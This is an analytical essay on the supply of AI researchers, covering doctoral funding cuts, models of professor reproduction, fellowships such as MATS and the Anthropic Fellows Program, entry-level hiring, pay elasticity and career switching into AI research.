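Federal research grants pay for much of American doctoral training, and since the start of 2025 universities have been less sure of getting them. In *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, Emily Miller and Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities report that 55 large research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, after a substantial fall the year before. These figures cover all subjects, so computing may have done better or worse. The association represents these universities and has an interest in showing that cuts do harm, but the count comes from the universities' own admissions records.

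Miller and Smith attribute the fall to several changes at the agencies. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation have cancelled grants already awarded and have been slow to make new ones, despite adequate budgets from Congress. Political appointees must now review some proposals, which takes longer. The administration has also proposed deep budget cuts, and universities have to plan for the chance that an agency such as the National Science Foundation might lose more than half its budget. A department that admits a student commits to supporting the student for five or six years, so uncertainty about later years can stop an admission even when there is money for the first. Some universities now let departments admit only students whose funding is already secure, and many have paused doctoral admissions, including in AI.

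The supply of applicants has also weakened. Applications from abroad for autumn 2026 fell by 21% across all subjects, while domestic applications rose by 3%. If the same changes happened in computing, the Taulbee departments would still have received about 29,600 applications, nearly 50% more than in 2022, though they might lose some of the applicants they most wanted.

Part of the fall in new places may be temporary. Students who lost their grants have had to change topic or supervisor, in some cases delaying their degrees by more than a year, and universities often support them with emergency money that could have funded new students. The computing departments also had a record number of doctoral students in 2025, after several large intakes. If crowding explains much of the decline, the number of new students should recover around 2027–2029, when the large year groups leave. If lost grants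 explain it, total enrolment will shrink as those students graduate, and places will not recover until funding does. The 15% fall in computing intake in 2025, when applications were at their highest, fits either explanation.

### The reproduction number of professors

Suppose that money returned and every department could fund as many students as it could supervise. The number of professors would then set the limit, and universities make professors out of earlier doctoral students. Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed a measure from the study of epidemics to describe this. The basic reproduction number, R0, of a disease is the number of people that one patient infects on average in a population where nobody is immune. For professors, it is the number of doctoral students that one professor trains to graduation over a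 career:

R0 = (doctorates awarded in a year ÷ number of professors) × 20

The 20 is an average career length in years. If the number of posts is constant, each professor needs only one successor, so about 1 in R0 graduates can become a professor. For engineering as a whole, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues found an R0 of 7.8 in 2011, which means about 13% of graduates could become professors.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, using data from the American Society of Engineering Education. They left out 2019 because the staff counts for that year were plainly wrong. They reported the share of graduates who would not get a post, and the other figures below follow from that share.

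| Years | R0, computer science departments inside engineering schools | R0, computer science departments elsewhere | Doctorates per professor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0.34–0.35 |
| 2010–2013 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.38 |
| 2014–2017 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 0.39–0.43 |
| 2018–2021 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 0.40–0.41 |

In the 2025 Taulbee Survey the median programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates for each tenure-track professor, which makes R0 about 9.

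The growth of doctoral training is limited by how many of each professor's students become professors and how soon they do. A new professor's first student graduates after about six years and the last near the end of a 20-year career, so the average student graduates about 13 years after the professor was hired. If three of a professor's nine students become professors, the number of professors triples every 13 years, or grows 9% a year. As long as each professor still produces 0.45 doctorates a year, the number of doctorates must eventually grow at that rate too.

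| Share of graduates who become professors | Successors per professor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1 | 0% |
| 14% (recent pattern) | 1.25 | 1.7% |
| 33% (all who now enter academia) | 3 | 9% |
| 100% | 9 | 18% |

The 14% is an estimate that combines two groups. Nearly 9% of the new doctorates in computer and information sciences who reported their plans in 2023 were going straight into tenure-track posts, according to figures in the National Academies report. Another 16% were going to postdoctoral positions, and Roy and colleagues cite research that about a third of postdoctoral researchers in engineering and the physical sciences find a tenure-track post within five or six years of graduating. Adding a third of the 16% to the 9% gives about 14%. The predicted growth of 1.7% a year is close to the actual growth in the Taulbee departments, where the number of professors rose by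 2.3% a year between 2020 and 2025, despite a fall in the last year.

Even if every graduate became a professor, as in the 100% row, doctoral output could not grow much faster than 18% a year, and no graduates would be left for the laboratories. A frontier laboratory that doubles every year is growing several times faster than the universities that train its most specialised staff could grow, however graduates were divided between the two. In practice universities stay far below this ceiling because they do not create the professorships needed to reach it. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) models hiring as the sum of posts that open when someone leaves and new posts that a university adds when it expands. The number of professors grows only through the new posts, however many candidates there are.

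Universities have trouble filling even the posts they have. In 2025, surveyed computing departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors and hired 303. Among unfilled searches of all kinds, departments blamed rejected offers in 46% of cases and a lack of suitable candidates in 21%. The survey does not record where the people who declined went, though higher-paid jobs in industry are an obvious possibility.

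Universities lose fewer computing professors to industry than is often supposed. In 2025, 7.5% of departing professors went to industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to another university. Excluding moves between universities, which do not change the total, about 12% of departures were to industry. The share could be much higher in AI, where companies compete hardest, and the professors who leave may supervise more students than most. Few people return from industry to supervise students. Industry supplied 13% of new hires in 2025, mostly for teaching and other posts outside the tenure track.

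### Whether each professor could train more students

The ceiling is based on each professor continuing to graduate 0.45 doctoral students a year. This rate equals the number of students per professor divided by the years each student takes, so universities can raise it with larger groups or shorter programmes.

Research groups grew between 2020 and 2025. The number of computer science doctoral students in the Taulbee departments rose by 24.8% while the number of professors rose by 12.3%, so each professor had about 11% more students. Doctorates per professor rose by about a third, a clear break from the flat period that Roy and colleagues found after 2014. Some of that rise is probably temporary, because it includes students delayed by the pandemic. The number of students per professor is a steadier guide, and it suggests that larger groups have been adding about 2% a year to capacity.

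Universities seem able to produce more doctorates. The typical professor graduates 0.45 doctoral students a year, and each student takes six or seven years, so a professor has only about three at a time. Many professors could supervise more if someone paid for them, which is another reason to think that funding is usually the first limit. AI may be an exception, because student demand is highest there and popular professors may already have as many students as they can usefully advise. The published ratio does not separate AI from the rest of computing.

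The median time from starting graduate school to the doctorate also fell, from 7.8 years in 2018 to 7 in 2023. With the same number of funded places, this allows about 11% more doctorates a year. But new researchers are not entering the field any younger, since the time from bachelor's degree to doctorate rose from 8.2 to 8.6 years over the same period. This may be because more people work before they return to university.

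Industry co-supervision, in which a company funds a student and one of its researchers shares the supervision, would ease both limits. About 60% of new computing doctorates go into industry each year, so the number of people outside universities who are qualified to advise students must be growing quickly. But the arrangement looks promising mainly because its limits are untested. There seem to be no national figures on how many students train this way, and a laboratory that keeps its methods secret has reasons not to let students write theses about them.

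Changes of this sort raise the number of doctorates, but each can happen only once. Suppose professors supervised six students each instead of three, and the average student finished in five years instead of seven. There would then be 2.8 times as many doctorates per professor each year. If universities made these changes over ten years without adding professors, output would grow by about 11% a year, faster than in any recent decade. They would also need twice as many funded places, but they are currently cutting places. Afterwards, output would grow only as fast as the number of professors, unless groups became even larger.

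## Routes into AI research without a doctorate

Frontier laboratories have grown faster than universities could supply PhD graduates, and many of their researchers do not have a doctorate. Anthropic seems to be the only frontier laboratory that publishes a figure. About half of its technical staff have PhDs, according to its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, and some of the others never went to college. About half had no machine learning experience before they joined.

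Anthropic does not explain how it counted the technical staff who have doctorates. The July 2025 version of its page *Join the team making AI safe* already gave "about half", and the company's technical staff have more than doubled since then. Either Anthropic has hired people with and without doctorates in nearly equal numbers, or it has not updated the figure. The older version also specified "a PhD of some sort", so the doctorate may be in any subject. The figure includes product engineers, who are probably less likely than researchers to have a doctorate, so the share among researchers may be above half.

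If technical staff made up 56% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September 2026, there were about 3,000 of them, roughly 1,800 more than a year earlier. If roughly half of those 1,800 had doctorates, that is about 900 people, about twice the 442 new AI doctoral graduates counted in the United States and Canada in 2024. So most of Anthropic's hires with doctorates probably earned them in other fields, other countries or earlier years.

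There seems to be no sound figure for the share of researchers without doctorates at the other laboratories or among the people credited on major model papers. Author lists give names without degrees, so someone has to look up each person, and people with doctorates are easier to find because they leave a trail of publications. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* covers 223 people credited on five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, nearly all of whom had studied or trained in China. It draws on their research output, citations and affiliations, but a university affiliation does not show which degree someone finished there. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study* lists degrees by name, including at least one contributor whose highest listed degree is a master's, but only for people its author could trace.

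### What the job postings ask for

Some job postings at AI laboratories are stricter than the laboratories' general hiring policies. Anthropic tells applicants that it does not require a PhD, but a research post it advertised in January 2026 required at least a master's degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field, along with strong software engineering skills.

Nobody appears to have counted degree requirements across the laboratories' job postings. The closest study is *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Denain and Hutcheson (2026). They sorted postings collected in early March 2026 by function and found few research jobs.

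| Share of open posts | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | | 12% | | 7% |
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Of which, helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |

Denain and Hutcheson also report that 21 chip development posts made up 3% of OpenAI's list, so the whole list had about 700 posts, about 50 of them in research. The number of researchers OpenAI wanted could have been higher or lower than 50 because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or to none.

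Experience may keep more people out than degrees do. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a personal project that collects postings directly from the hiring systems of AI safety organisations, found 69 posts. Only 11 gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. Eleven is a tiny sample, but Anthropic's own job board had a nearly identical share of early-career posts. Epoch AI's archive of laboratory postings would allow a much larger count.

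### Residencies and fellowships

A residency is a paid, fixed-term job in which newcomers train alongside a company's own researchers. Current figures on how many residents AI laboratories take, and what they do afterwards, are hard to find. Anthropic offers no internships. Its nearest equivalent is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, or roughly 115 a year.

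Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program now spend four months on a research question proposed by an Anthropic mentor, usually aiming to publish a paper. They need no doctorate, publications or previous machine-learning experience. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school. The programme began with AI safety but now has tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, which are closer to making models more capable.

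Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety work at Anthropic. If that rate holds for recent cohorts, about 40 fellows a year do so, equal to around 2% of the technical staff Anthropic added in its latest year.

MATS, a non-profit fellowship in AI safety, is larger and has published unusual detail about its selection. In summer 2026 it received 2,210 completed applications and made about 120 offers, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria, and for the main, experimental track MATS combined the scores as follows:

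total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0 if an applicant's experience matched the chosen projects directly, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. Someone who scored 80 on everything would get a total of 80 with directly relevant experience but 64 with distant experience. About 600 of the highest scorers then applied to individual mentors, who chose among them. So MATS admits newcomers to the field, but they have to do considerably better on the other measures to compete.

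The tests have since changed. According to MATS, applicants for the winter 2027 cohort took a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advanced to the experimental assessments could face a coding test of three to five hours. The basic programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

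MATS took 446 fellows in its first four years, or about 110 a year. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, so it would take about 360 fellows a year if each cohort has 120.

| Route | Length | Yearly intake | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | about 115 | over 35% join Anthropic |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, plus an optional 6–12 months | about 360 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
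| New AI doctorates, US and Canada, 2024 | about 7 years | 442 | 288 to industry, 145 to academic posts |

Together the two fellowships could soon take about 475 people a year, slightly more than the number of new AI doctorates in the last row. They do not amount to a second supply of the same size, though. The fellowships recruit internationally, some people do both, and a fellow may already have a doctorate or be studying for one. Of the applicants to the MATS cohort before summer 2026, 28% were at doctoral level, 36% at master's level and 35% at bachelor's level. (The figures for summer 2026 itself add up to only 75%, and MATS's written summary of the trend contradicts its table, so these shares are approximate.)

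The placement rates are also weak evidence of how many researchers the fellowships create. MATS accepts about one in 18 applicants, and many of those it accepts would probably have found research jobs anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, which MATS's applicant scores should make possible.

### Master's degrees, engineering and independent work

Master's programmes are a bigger source of trained people than the fellowships, but nobody has measured how many of their graduates do research. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), the number of graduates in AI-related subjects in the United States has risen significantly over a decade, and bachelor's and master's degrees account for most of the growth. Some of these graduates go straight to a laboratory, but many more become software engineers, some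 of whom move into research later.

The entry test for software engineers is mainly an interview with live coding. Anthropic advises engineers to apply as engineers, even if they want to do research, because they will do better in the interviews. Once hired, they share the title "Member of Technical Staff" with the researchers. Engineers are authors on all of the company's papers, often first authors. According to the older version of the careers page, candidates tend to be strong in either engineering or research, with few in between.

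Many people want these jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI together draw 51% of requests for company-specific coaching at interviewing.io, a service that prepares people for technical interviews, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Mobile and frontend demand drops, AI and FDE surges*. This share probably exaggerates the two companies' place in the wider job market, because it covers only people willing to pay for coaching.

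It is harder to say how many transfers add someone to the field. According to *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, many of the company's technical staff came from companies that already had large machine-learning research units, such as Google, Nvidia and Meta. *Careers at OpenAI*, Yu's blog post for a recruitment company, cites an analysis of 1,300 LinkedIn profiles in which about a quarter of all hires came from Google and nearly half from Meta, Apple and Microsoft combined. Some of these people were already AI researchers, and others wrote different kinds of software. The best evidence that transfers enlarge the field, as well as moving researchers between employers, is Anthropic's claim that about half its technical staff arrived without machine-learning experience.

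Independent research has no fixed length and no admissions process. Anthropic asks applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their CV. This helps people without the usual credentials, but people with no degree at all made up at most 2% of MATS applicants in every cohort from the sixth to the tenth.

### What limits these routes

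*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the ten companies followed by Zeki Data, a British data firm, had 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering in August 2026. Zeki counts research scientists, research engineers and members of technical staff, and leaves out managers, interns and customer-facing staff. This count is closer to the size of the research workforce than total headcount is, but it still includes some product engineers and may miss people with little public information about them.

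Nolan reports that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. She probably means the number of staff, since she compares it with headcount growth of 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At 23%, the ten companies would need about 4,800 more people in the next year, in addition to replacing anyone who left. The fellows from both programmes would fill a tenth of those jobs even if they all joined, and many go to non-profits or start companies instead.

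Mentors' time is the most obvious reason the fellowships are not larger. MATS had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows each, and many of the mentors are full-time researchers at the laboratories. Screening by language model saves them time in choosing fellows but not in teaching them. How much the fellowships could add to the workforce follows from three numbers:

growth from fellowships = share of researchers who mentor × fellows per mentor per year × share of fellows who stay

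If a mentor takes 1.2 fellows a year and 75% of them stay in the field, each mentor adds 0.9 researchers a year. To supply 23% growth this way, about one researcher in four would have to mentor every year. Even if every researcher mentored, growth would be 90%, short of Anthropic's 152%. Mentors could triple the number of researchers they add by taking fellows in all three yearly cohorts, but they would have much less time for their own research. These figures ignore people who leave the field, so the share of researchers who would have to mentor is higher.

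Fellowships can still expand much faster than doctoral programmes. A doctorate takes around 340 weeks, while a MATS fellowship takes 10 to 12, or a little over 60 with the longest extension. A former fellow may also be ready to mentor after a few years, whereas a professor's average student graduates about 13 years after the professor was hired. But a programme this short cannot teach much from scratch, so it has to choose people who already program well and can reason about experiments.

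Computing power limits what fellows learn more than it limits how many a programme can take. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 of computing power a month, which comes to around $7 million for 115 fellows a year. Based on the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. MATS has less to spend, but it raised its allowance from $12,000 a fellow in summer 2026 to $24,000 for winter 2027. These sums pay for experiments on small or existing models but are far below the cost of training a frontier model. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page.

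Frontier researchers have to learn much of what they know after they are hired, because only a few companies train models at the frontier and those companies publish less than they used to. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Know-how therefore spreads mostly when people change jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces many of the people who built today's frontier models to Google Brain between 2013 and 2022, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who spent nine months at Google Brain before joining OpenAI. By Zeki's count, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

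Fast growth makes this kind of teaching harder, because there are fewer experienced people for each newcomer. Yu puts the average tenure of OpenAI's American employees at about 16 months. Fast growth alone could explain that figure, but such a short average tenure still means that people who have been there little more than a year must be teaching the next arrivals.

### Whether the first rung is closing

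Engineers can transfer into research only if a company first hired them as beginners, and companies are hiring proportionally fewer beginners. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Unless the company at least tripled its technical hiring over the same period, it also hired fewer juniors in absolute terms.

The change in the wider industry is smaller. TechTree's *Global State of Talent 2026* (2026), a recruitment vendor's report, shows entry-level and junior staff falling from 59% of technology hires in 2019 to 47% in the latest figures, while engineering hiring ran 13% above its 2019 level. If both figures describe the same jobs, companies hired about 10% fewer junior people than in 2019 and about 46% more experienced ones. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), from a venture capital firm, describes a similar pattern at large technology companies,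 where engineering held up better than nearly every other function but the way in for new graduates was "narrower than ever".

The best-known evidence that AI is responsible comes from "Canaries", a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is destroying jobs in general, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

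Other researchers see less damage. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, finds job growth in the occupations young graduates tend to enter. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen only slightly in three years. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* uses a different measure of exposure, which rates a job as more exposed if AI could do its tasks and people already use Claude for them at work, especially to automate them. AI Directory's *Anthropic report finds AI job impacts are limited so far*, a summary on a software-listings site, reports that Anthropic's economists found no broad job losses but early signs of slower hiring of young workers in exposed occupations.

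A fall among young workers in a few occupations can coexist with growth for graduates overall, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The disagreement is mainly over what caused the fall. TechTree's figures show global hiring peaking in 2022 and then falling for three years, and companies that stop hiring shut out beginners first, regardless of their views on AI. Programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, but it also had a hiring boom before 2022, so a difference between exposed and unexposed jobs may reflect the end of that boom rather than an effect of AI. Comparing workers within the same company removes some of this problem. The next few years should help identify the cause, because a gap caused by the slump should close as hiring recovers, while one caused by AI should widen as the tools improve.

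For AI research the immediate effect is probably small. The field needs few beginners compared with the software industry, and the fellowships, which do not require a previous job, reject far more people than they accept. The later effect could be larger, because if laboratories keep asking for about four years' experience, a graduate who cannot find a first engineering job in 2026 will not qualify in 2030. Laboratories can now hire engineers who learned their trade during the boom that ended in 2022, but that group will not grow.

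## Pay and career switching

Employers who need more researchers than universities and fellowships can train may offer more money. Economists measure how well this works with the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of researchers that follows a 1% rise in pay. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every level of pay, the number of researchers L depends on their pay w as follows:

L ∝ w^ε

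Doubling the workforce requires pay to rise by a factor of 2^(1/ε), where ε is the elasticity of labor supply. Pay must quadruple if ε is 0.5, double if it is 1, and rise by about 41% if it is 2. These increases are relative to pay in other jobs the same people could do, so a raise that every other employer matches attracts nobody.

Doubling the workforce costs more than the newcomers' salaries, because existing staff will want the higher rate too. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, starts from the fact that spending on researchers, E, equals their number, N, times their average pay:

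E = N × w

Paul Romer, an economist then at Stanford, criticised American tax credits and grants for company research, which he thought might raise scientists' pay without adding any scientists. Combining his equation with the supply formula gives the number of researchers a given sum can hire. If total spending on pay doubles, the number of researchers is multiplied by 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

| Supply elasticity | Pay needed to double the workforce | Total pay bill after doubling | Extra researchers if the pay bill doubles |
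|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times | 26% |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 41% |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 2.8 times | 59% |
| 5.4 | 1.14 times | 2.3 times | 79% |

Economists have found elasticities near both ends of this table. The low estimates mostly describe responses within a few years, and the high ones describe responses over a decade.

### Money that goes into pay

The best-known evidence for a low elasticity comes from the economist Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared changes in federal research spending with scientists' pay in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee estimated, according to Romer, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers'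 pay by 5%. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise, according to the journalist Virginia Postrel's column *rerouting the pork barrel*. This makes it more likely that the spending caused the pay rises, since a general boom in engineering would have raised pay in those fields too.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a government dollar buys may be 30–50% too high. The correction should be smaller for AI, because salaries made up most research spending in the period he studied but make up much less of it at a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Even if each of the company's 5,300 employees cost $1.5 million a year, their pay would come to about $8 billion.

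He also found that when one rich buyer drives up scientists' pay, everyone else who employs them has to pay more too. This finding applies more directly to AI. In the 1980s the buyer was the Pentagon, and firms without federal contracts lost out. Today universities, public institutes and smaller companies have to compete with the AI laboratories' offers.

Romer blamed the weak supply of scientists partly on universities. He argued that a liberal arts university with a fixed number of professors in each subject has little reason to expand its science departments when scientists' pay rises, and that its science professors can keep classes small by marking harshly. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Students also lacked information about pay. Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading science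 and engineering departments for application material, and none said what their graduates earned, even when he asked again. Seven out of ten business schools included this information in their first reply.

Newspapers report AI researchers' salaries, so people can hardly be staying out of the field now because they don't know what it pays. University places are still in short supply, as the rationing at Berkeley shows.

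### Numbers that respond over a decade

Within a year, hardly anyone can respond to higher pay except people who already have the skills. Over a decade, students can choose other degrees, people in neighbouring fields can retrain, and universities can hire teachers. Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015), in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, built a model that includes most of this. Employers in the model can hire new computing graduates, Americans in other scientific and technical jobs, or foreigners on temporary visas. Students choose a subject at 20. Every year from 22 to 65, each worker then decides whether to stay in the same occupation or switch. The chance of switching into computing in a given year is, in simplified form:

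p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(G − c)/σ))

G is the gain from moving, which combines the differences in pay and later prospects with how much people like the work on average. The cost of switching, c, rises with age, and σ measures how much individual tastes vary.

If the cost exceeds the gain by 4σ, 1.8% of people switch each year. If a pay rise cuts the difference to 3σ, 4.7% switch, more than two and a half times as many. But if 50% of workers were already switching, the same rise would lift the share only to 73%. An elasticity measured while a field is small and its neighbours are large will therefore overstate the response later, when the people who were easiest to persuade have already moved.

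Bound and colleagues fitted the model to American data on pay, employment and degrees from 1994 to 2004. They treated the spread of the internet as a jump in demand unrelated to supply, which let them estimate how supply responds from how numbers and pay rose together. The long-run elasticity was about 5.4 for American workers. For students choosing the subject it was about 11.6, far above the 2.5 to 4.5 that Ryoo and Rosen had found for engineering as a whole. Workers' elasticity was much lower one year after a pay rise than in the long run, but students responded almost at once.

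Between 1990 and 2000 the number of computer scientists and software developers rose by 161%, or about 10% a year, while their median pay rose by only 18% after inflation. The formula then gives an elasticity of about 5.8. This elasticity includes foreign workers, who made up nearly 30% of the increase during the boom. *Pathways to Adjustment* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2013) found that pay rose more and employment less in the 1970s, when the microprocessor set off a similar boom. Part of the difference was that employers in the 1990s could recruit from a larger pool of skilled people abroad.

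Higher pay can also increase the supply of workers without much immigration. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* describes petroleum engineering in the United States, where a generation was retiring as oil prices and exploration surged in the early 2000s. Starting salaries rose sharply, and universities quadrupled their yearly number of graduates between 2003 and 2013, an average increase of about 15% a year. Almost all of the new graduates were American students. However, a small subject can quadruple its graduates more easily than a large one, and quadrupling yearly graduates enlarges the profession by much less than four times.

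These cases suggest that AI research could grow by 10–15% a year for a decade with modest pay rises, at least in the jobs closest to ordinary software engineering. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the field, because most computing jobs in the 1990s needed a bachelor's degree at most, whereas a frontier researcher needs experience that only a few companies provide. The model of Bound and colleagues also assumes unlimited university places, though they admit that a limit would slow the response. It predicted that enrolment would recover from 2006 as pay rose, but enrolment did not recover, for reasons they say they do not understand well.

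### What AI researchers earn

Pay at the top of the field rose several times over in two years. In November 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI was offering senior Google researchers packages worth $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in shares. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded that only a few people in senior roles had received offers on that scale.

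Some offers that summer were larger still. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted a package from Meta worth about $250 million over four years. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta also made an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Such figures come from leaks and rivals, and much of the money depends on share prices, so they are rough guides to what anyone received.

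Pay for ordinary staff rose less, but the increase affected far more people. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. By October 2026, according to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's planned stock market listing could leave some early employees with more than $100 million each. Most of that wealth comes from the increased value of old awards, so it is weak evidence of what new recruits are offered. It could even shrink the workforce slightly, since those employees could afford to stop working.

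There seems to be no consistent annual data on a typical AI researcher's pay since 2023, so nobody can estimate an elasticity for AI research the way Bound and colleagues did for computing.

### New people or the same people

High pay could bring new people into AI research or move existing researchers between companies. The 2025 offers seem to have mostly moved existing researchers, since Meta was bidding for people who already worked in the field, often at direct competitors. The supply of researchers is much more elastic for one company than for the whole field, because a single company can raise its pay and hire from its rivals.

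A company may gain from such bidding even when it adds nothing to the field. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) describes how an established firm can hire researchers at high pay partly to make them too expensive for newcomers. In the paper's model, the established firm sets the pay first, and a start-up then enters only if its chance of success times the profit it would make covers the cost of a researcher. If success is worth $1 billion and a researcher costs $1 million, any start-up with a chance above 0.1% enters. If a researcher costs $10 million, the chance must be above 1%, and many start-ups stay out.

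The tactic works best when few new researchers respond to higher pay, so Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured how readily inventors move between fields. They linked US patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to estimates of each patent's value based on share prices. When the average value of patents in a research field rose by 1%, only 0.14% more inventors applied for patents in it. That response fell from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards. They think researchers have become more specialised, which makes changing fields harder.

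These numbers understate the response to pay because most of a patent's value goes to the company that owns it. If inventors' pay rose by 0.1% for each 1% rise in patent value, the same response would imply a pay elasticity of 1.4. The study also covers every kind of invention, and AI may be easier to enter than fields such as drug chemistry. Still, it is the closest thing to a study that follows researchers between fields, and it gives little support to elasticities above 5.

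Both readings of AI pay may be right over different periods. In an extended version of their model, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that high pay today draws more researchers into the field later, which reduces the benefit to a firm trying to keep researchers scarce. Meta's 2025 offers could therefore have moved only existing researchers that year and still persuaded some students to start careers in which they become productive around 2030.

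The ten companies that Zeki Data follows have grown their research and engineering staff by 23% a year since 2022. That growth includes people hired from universities and smaller firms, but moves between the ten cancel out. Growth this fast would have taken a pay rise of about 11% a year if the supply elasticity were 2, or 51% a year if it were 0.5. Reported pay at the top rose faster than either figure, but nobody knows how fast it rose lower down.

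Pay does not seem to limit growth at the entry level. MATS turns away about 17 out of 18 applicants, most of whom would presumably have accepted the present terms. Raising pay would attract more applicants without training anyone. No amount of money can produce more researchers with experience training frontier models within a year, so higher pay for this group mainly determines who employs them. Companies could spend some of the money on training new researchers, but rivals who later hired the trainees would get part of the benefit.

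### Where switchers come from

AI research has long attracted people from other fields. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models.

The table below gives rough sizes for the main sources in the United States. The software figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs. The science figures are the approximate number of new doctorates each year multiplied by 30, the assumed length of a career in years. They are probably too high, because universities awarded fewer doctorates in the past and some graduates went abroad.

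| Field | People | How many of them have the closest skills |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | about 1.7 million | A minority have worked on large distributed systems |
| Physics | up to 60,000 (about 2,000 doctorates a year) | Most can program and handle data |
| Mathematics and statistics | up to 60,000 (about 2,000 a year) | Statisticians are closest, pure mathematicians often program little |
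| Neuroscience | up to 30,000 (about 1,000 a year) | Mainly those in computational work |
| Quantitative finance | perhaps tens of thousands, with no official count | Most, though high pay makes them expensive to recruit |

Some of these people already work in AI, and the groups overlap, since many physicists become software developers or go into finance.

Most of the people who could switch into AI research are software developers. The ten companies need about 4,800 more people to grow by 23% in the next year. That is less than 0.3% of American software developers, but nearly as many as all the new doctorates in physics, mathematics and neuroscience combined. If the companies kept growing at that rate for a decade, they would need about 31,000 more people in the tenth year, or 1.8% of today's developers. Those three scientific fields could not supply that many even if every graduate switched.

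Nobody seems to have measured how long retraining takes. The length of a fellowship is closer to the minimum than the average, since fellows can already program well. An engineer who has built large computing systems might be useful on a research team within months. A mathematician who has never written production code, or a neuroscientist trained mainly in the laboratory, may need a year or more, and learning to choose good research questions takes longer for everyone. If switching is harder for older workers, as Bound and colleagues assume, the pool of likely switchers is much smaller than the number of people in each field.

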